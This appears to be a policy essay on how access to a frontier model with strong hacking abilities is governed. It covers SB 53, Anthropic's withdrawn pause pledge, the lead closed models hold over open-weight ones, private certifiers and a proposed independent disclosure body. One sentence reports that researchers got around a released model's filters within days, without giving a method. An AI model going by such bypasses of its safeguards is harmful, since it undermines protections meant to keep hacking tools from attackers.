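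California's SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk to accept. The EU code requires signatories to consider certain risks, including cyberattacks, and to send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then question a company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Defenders can reasonably say that without these voluntary policies, lawmakers would have had less evidence to draw on. The companies had shown that such policies were practical and had exposed some of the policies' weaknesses. But lawmakers who copy what companies already do may settle for too little. A law based on the access programmes could, for example, require developers to publish their access criteria without requiring those criteria to be fair.

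The rules for reporting software flaws took many years to reach the law. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* follows a convention security researchers developed, which is to tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and usually wait 90 days before publishing it. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to have a policy for handling such reports. Researchers and software makers had argued in public for years about how long to wait before publishing flaws. Outsiders can't yet debate access programmes' refusals in this way, because they know too little about those decisions.

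### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A company can abandon a voluntary norm when it becomes a burden. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

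That argument may be right, but it weakens the promise most when competition is intense, which is when the public is most likely to need it. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness because it allows an exception when competitors make risky releases.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge after SB 53 came into force, and the act did not prevent this. The company had written a separate framework to comply with the act, so the pledge may never have been enforceable. Even if it had been, the act lets a developer change its framework.

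Two months later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, so a company can show restraint without such a pledge. The restraint did not last long either. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after saying that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards, and researchers reportedly got around the model's filters within days. Anthropic had always planned a wider release once its safeguards improved, but it alone decided when they were good enough.

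### Open-weight models and the time that restriction buys

Unlike a model that runs on its developer's computers, an open-weight model can't be restricted once people have downloaded it. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* therefore argues that restricting Mythos Preview helps only while it remains well ahead of the best open-weight models. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put the general gap between open and closed models at about four to eight months, and said it had narrowed.

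If that estimate also applied to hacking, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. The gap in hacking could be longer, because the Chinese model GLM‑5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic forecast that other companies would catch up within six to twelve months, but that forecast was not specifically about open-weight models.

Whether four to eight months is enough depends on who has to make the repair. Anthropic reports that a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. A browser maker can then send the patch to most users within days. But by October, Anthropic had reviewed the possible flaws it had found in open-source software at a rate of about 1,000 a month. At that rate, it would need nearly two more years to review the rest. A hospital may then wait longer for the maker of a scanner to approve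 an update. The extra time gained by restricting access is therefore most useful to large software companies, which have the staff to use it.

Restricting access can still help after open models catch up, if defenders keep getting each new model first, because they would search for flaws with a better tool than attackers have. But developers would have to restrict every new model, even when a competitor does not.

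### Competing private certifiers

Ball's plan would put private expertise under public authority by having the government authorise several competing private certifiers. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a higher standard of care and would get protection from some lawsuits.

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He prefers to certify the whole company instead of each model, because developers change their models almost weekly. A threshold that covers only the strongest models today may later cover small companies' models too. The certifiers could also pass safety information between competitors, which might raise antitrust problems if the companies did it themselves.

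A certifier could make access programmes more accountable. It might examine a random sample of refused applications and check whether Anthropic or OpenAI had followed its own published criteria. It could also look for signs that investors or large customers had been favoured. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit use but not how users are chosen. He does not present the list as complete, so a certifier could add user selection to it.

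The protection from lawsuits is harder to justify for access programmes. Suppose a developer admits a criminal gang that poses as a security firm, and the gang uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital may never find the gang, and if it sued the developer, certification would give the developer some protection. The bargain benefits hospitals only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would. Much also depends on whether the government would withdraw authorisation from a lax certifier.

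Voluntary participation also leaves Just Security's objection partly unanswered. A reckless developer could refuse certification and accept the risk of being sued. A foreign company that publishes its weights might have little to fear from an American court. California's SB 813, which began as a similar plan, is too recent to show whether private certifiers would be strict.

### The independent body that Anthropic suggested

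In June the Cloud Security Alliance supported Anthropic's suggestion of an independent body for large cybersecurity projects. The alliance argued that no single organisation could manage disclosure on this scale, and wanted software maintainers and users to have defined roles alongside AI developers and government agencies.

Some parts of such a body exist, including Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Anthropic also partners with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers deal with bug reports. But when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program in October, it kept most decisions about users for itself.

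An independent body would have problems of its own. If it held details of thousands of unpatched flaws, spies and criminals would have a strong reason to break in. Foreign maintainers might also distrust a body that included American intelligence agencies, because the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for its own use. The National Security Agency helps to run Gold Eagle. Funding from AI developers would create a conflict of interest, because the body would depend on the companies whose results it had to check.

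These problems are easier to manage if the body keeps less information. It could collect the dates on which developers reported flaws and maintainers repaired them, without storing the technical details. Those dates would settle whether maintainers had patched 217 flaws or 629. It could also collect applications and refusals from both companies and publish how long hospitals and utilities waited compared with large technology firms. But it would need authority over the developers' decisions to change who gets a model.
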